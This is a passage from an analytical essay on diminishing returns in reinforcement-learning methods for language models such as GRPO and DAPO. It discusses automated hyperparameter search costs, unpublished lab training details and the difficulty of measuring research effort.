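This result is evidence against the idea that there is little left to gain from GRPO, at least on tasks that researchers have not tuned for. It is weaker evidence about new algorithms, because the system only adjusts existing settings. There are also failures that no schedule could fix. In the chemistry task, nine types of problem stayed at 0% under every method, which Fang and colleagues attribute to skills the starting model lacks.

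Automated search also makes effort harder to measure. The language-model calls for all four tasks cost $48, but the training runs took roughly 4,200 to 10,000 GPU-hours per task. Gains per researcher could rise while gains per GPU-hour fall, and a test for fishing-out based only on the number of researchers would not detect the fall.

### What the laboratories do not publish

DAPO's developers complained that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 conceal key details of training. If DeepSeek already used something like DAPO's refinements, most of DAPO's 20-point gain over plain GRPO came from rediscovering ideas that are older than the published papers suggest.

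Publication lagged behind use more clearly with routing replay, which DeepSeek had used since its V3-0324 model, before Ma and colleagues published their version. Public progress can therefore speed up because labs release older private knowledge, or slow down because they become more secretive.

Closed laboratories might have found most of the easy refinements before open researchers did, in which case the published results understate how far these have run out. They might also have large improvements that no paper describes, in which case the published results overstate it. Their models' scores don't show which is true, because a better score could come from pretraining, data or longer runs as easily as from the algorithm.

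Effort is even harder to observe than results. A laboratory could compare the hours and compute it spent on each refinement, including failed attempts, with the compute that the refinement saved. Open groups rarely report failed attempts in their papers, so even for them, the effort behind a successful idea is mostly unknown.
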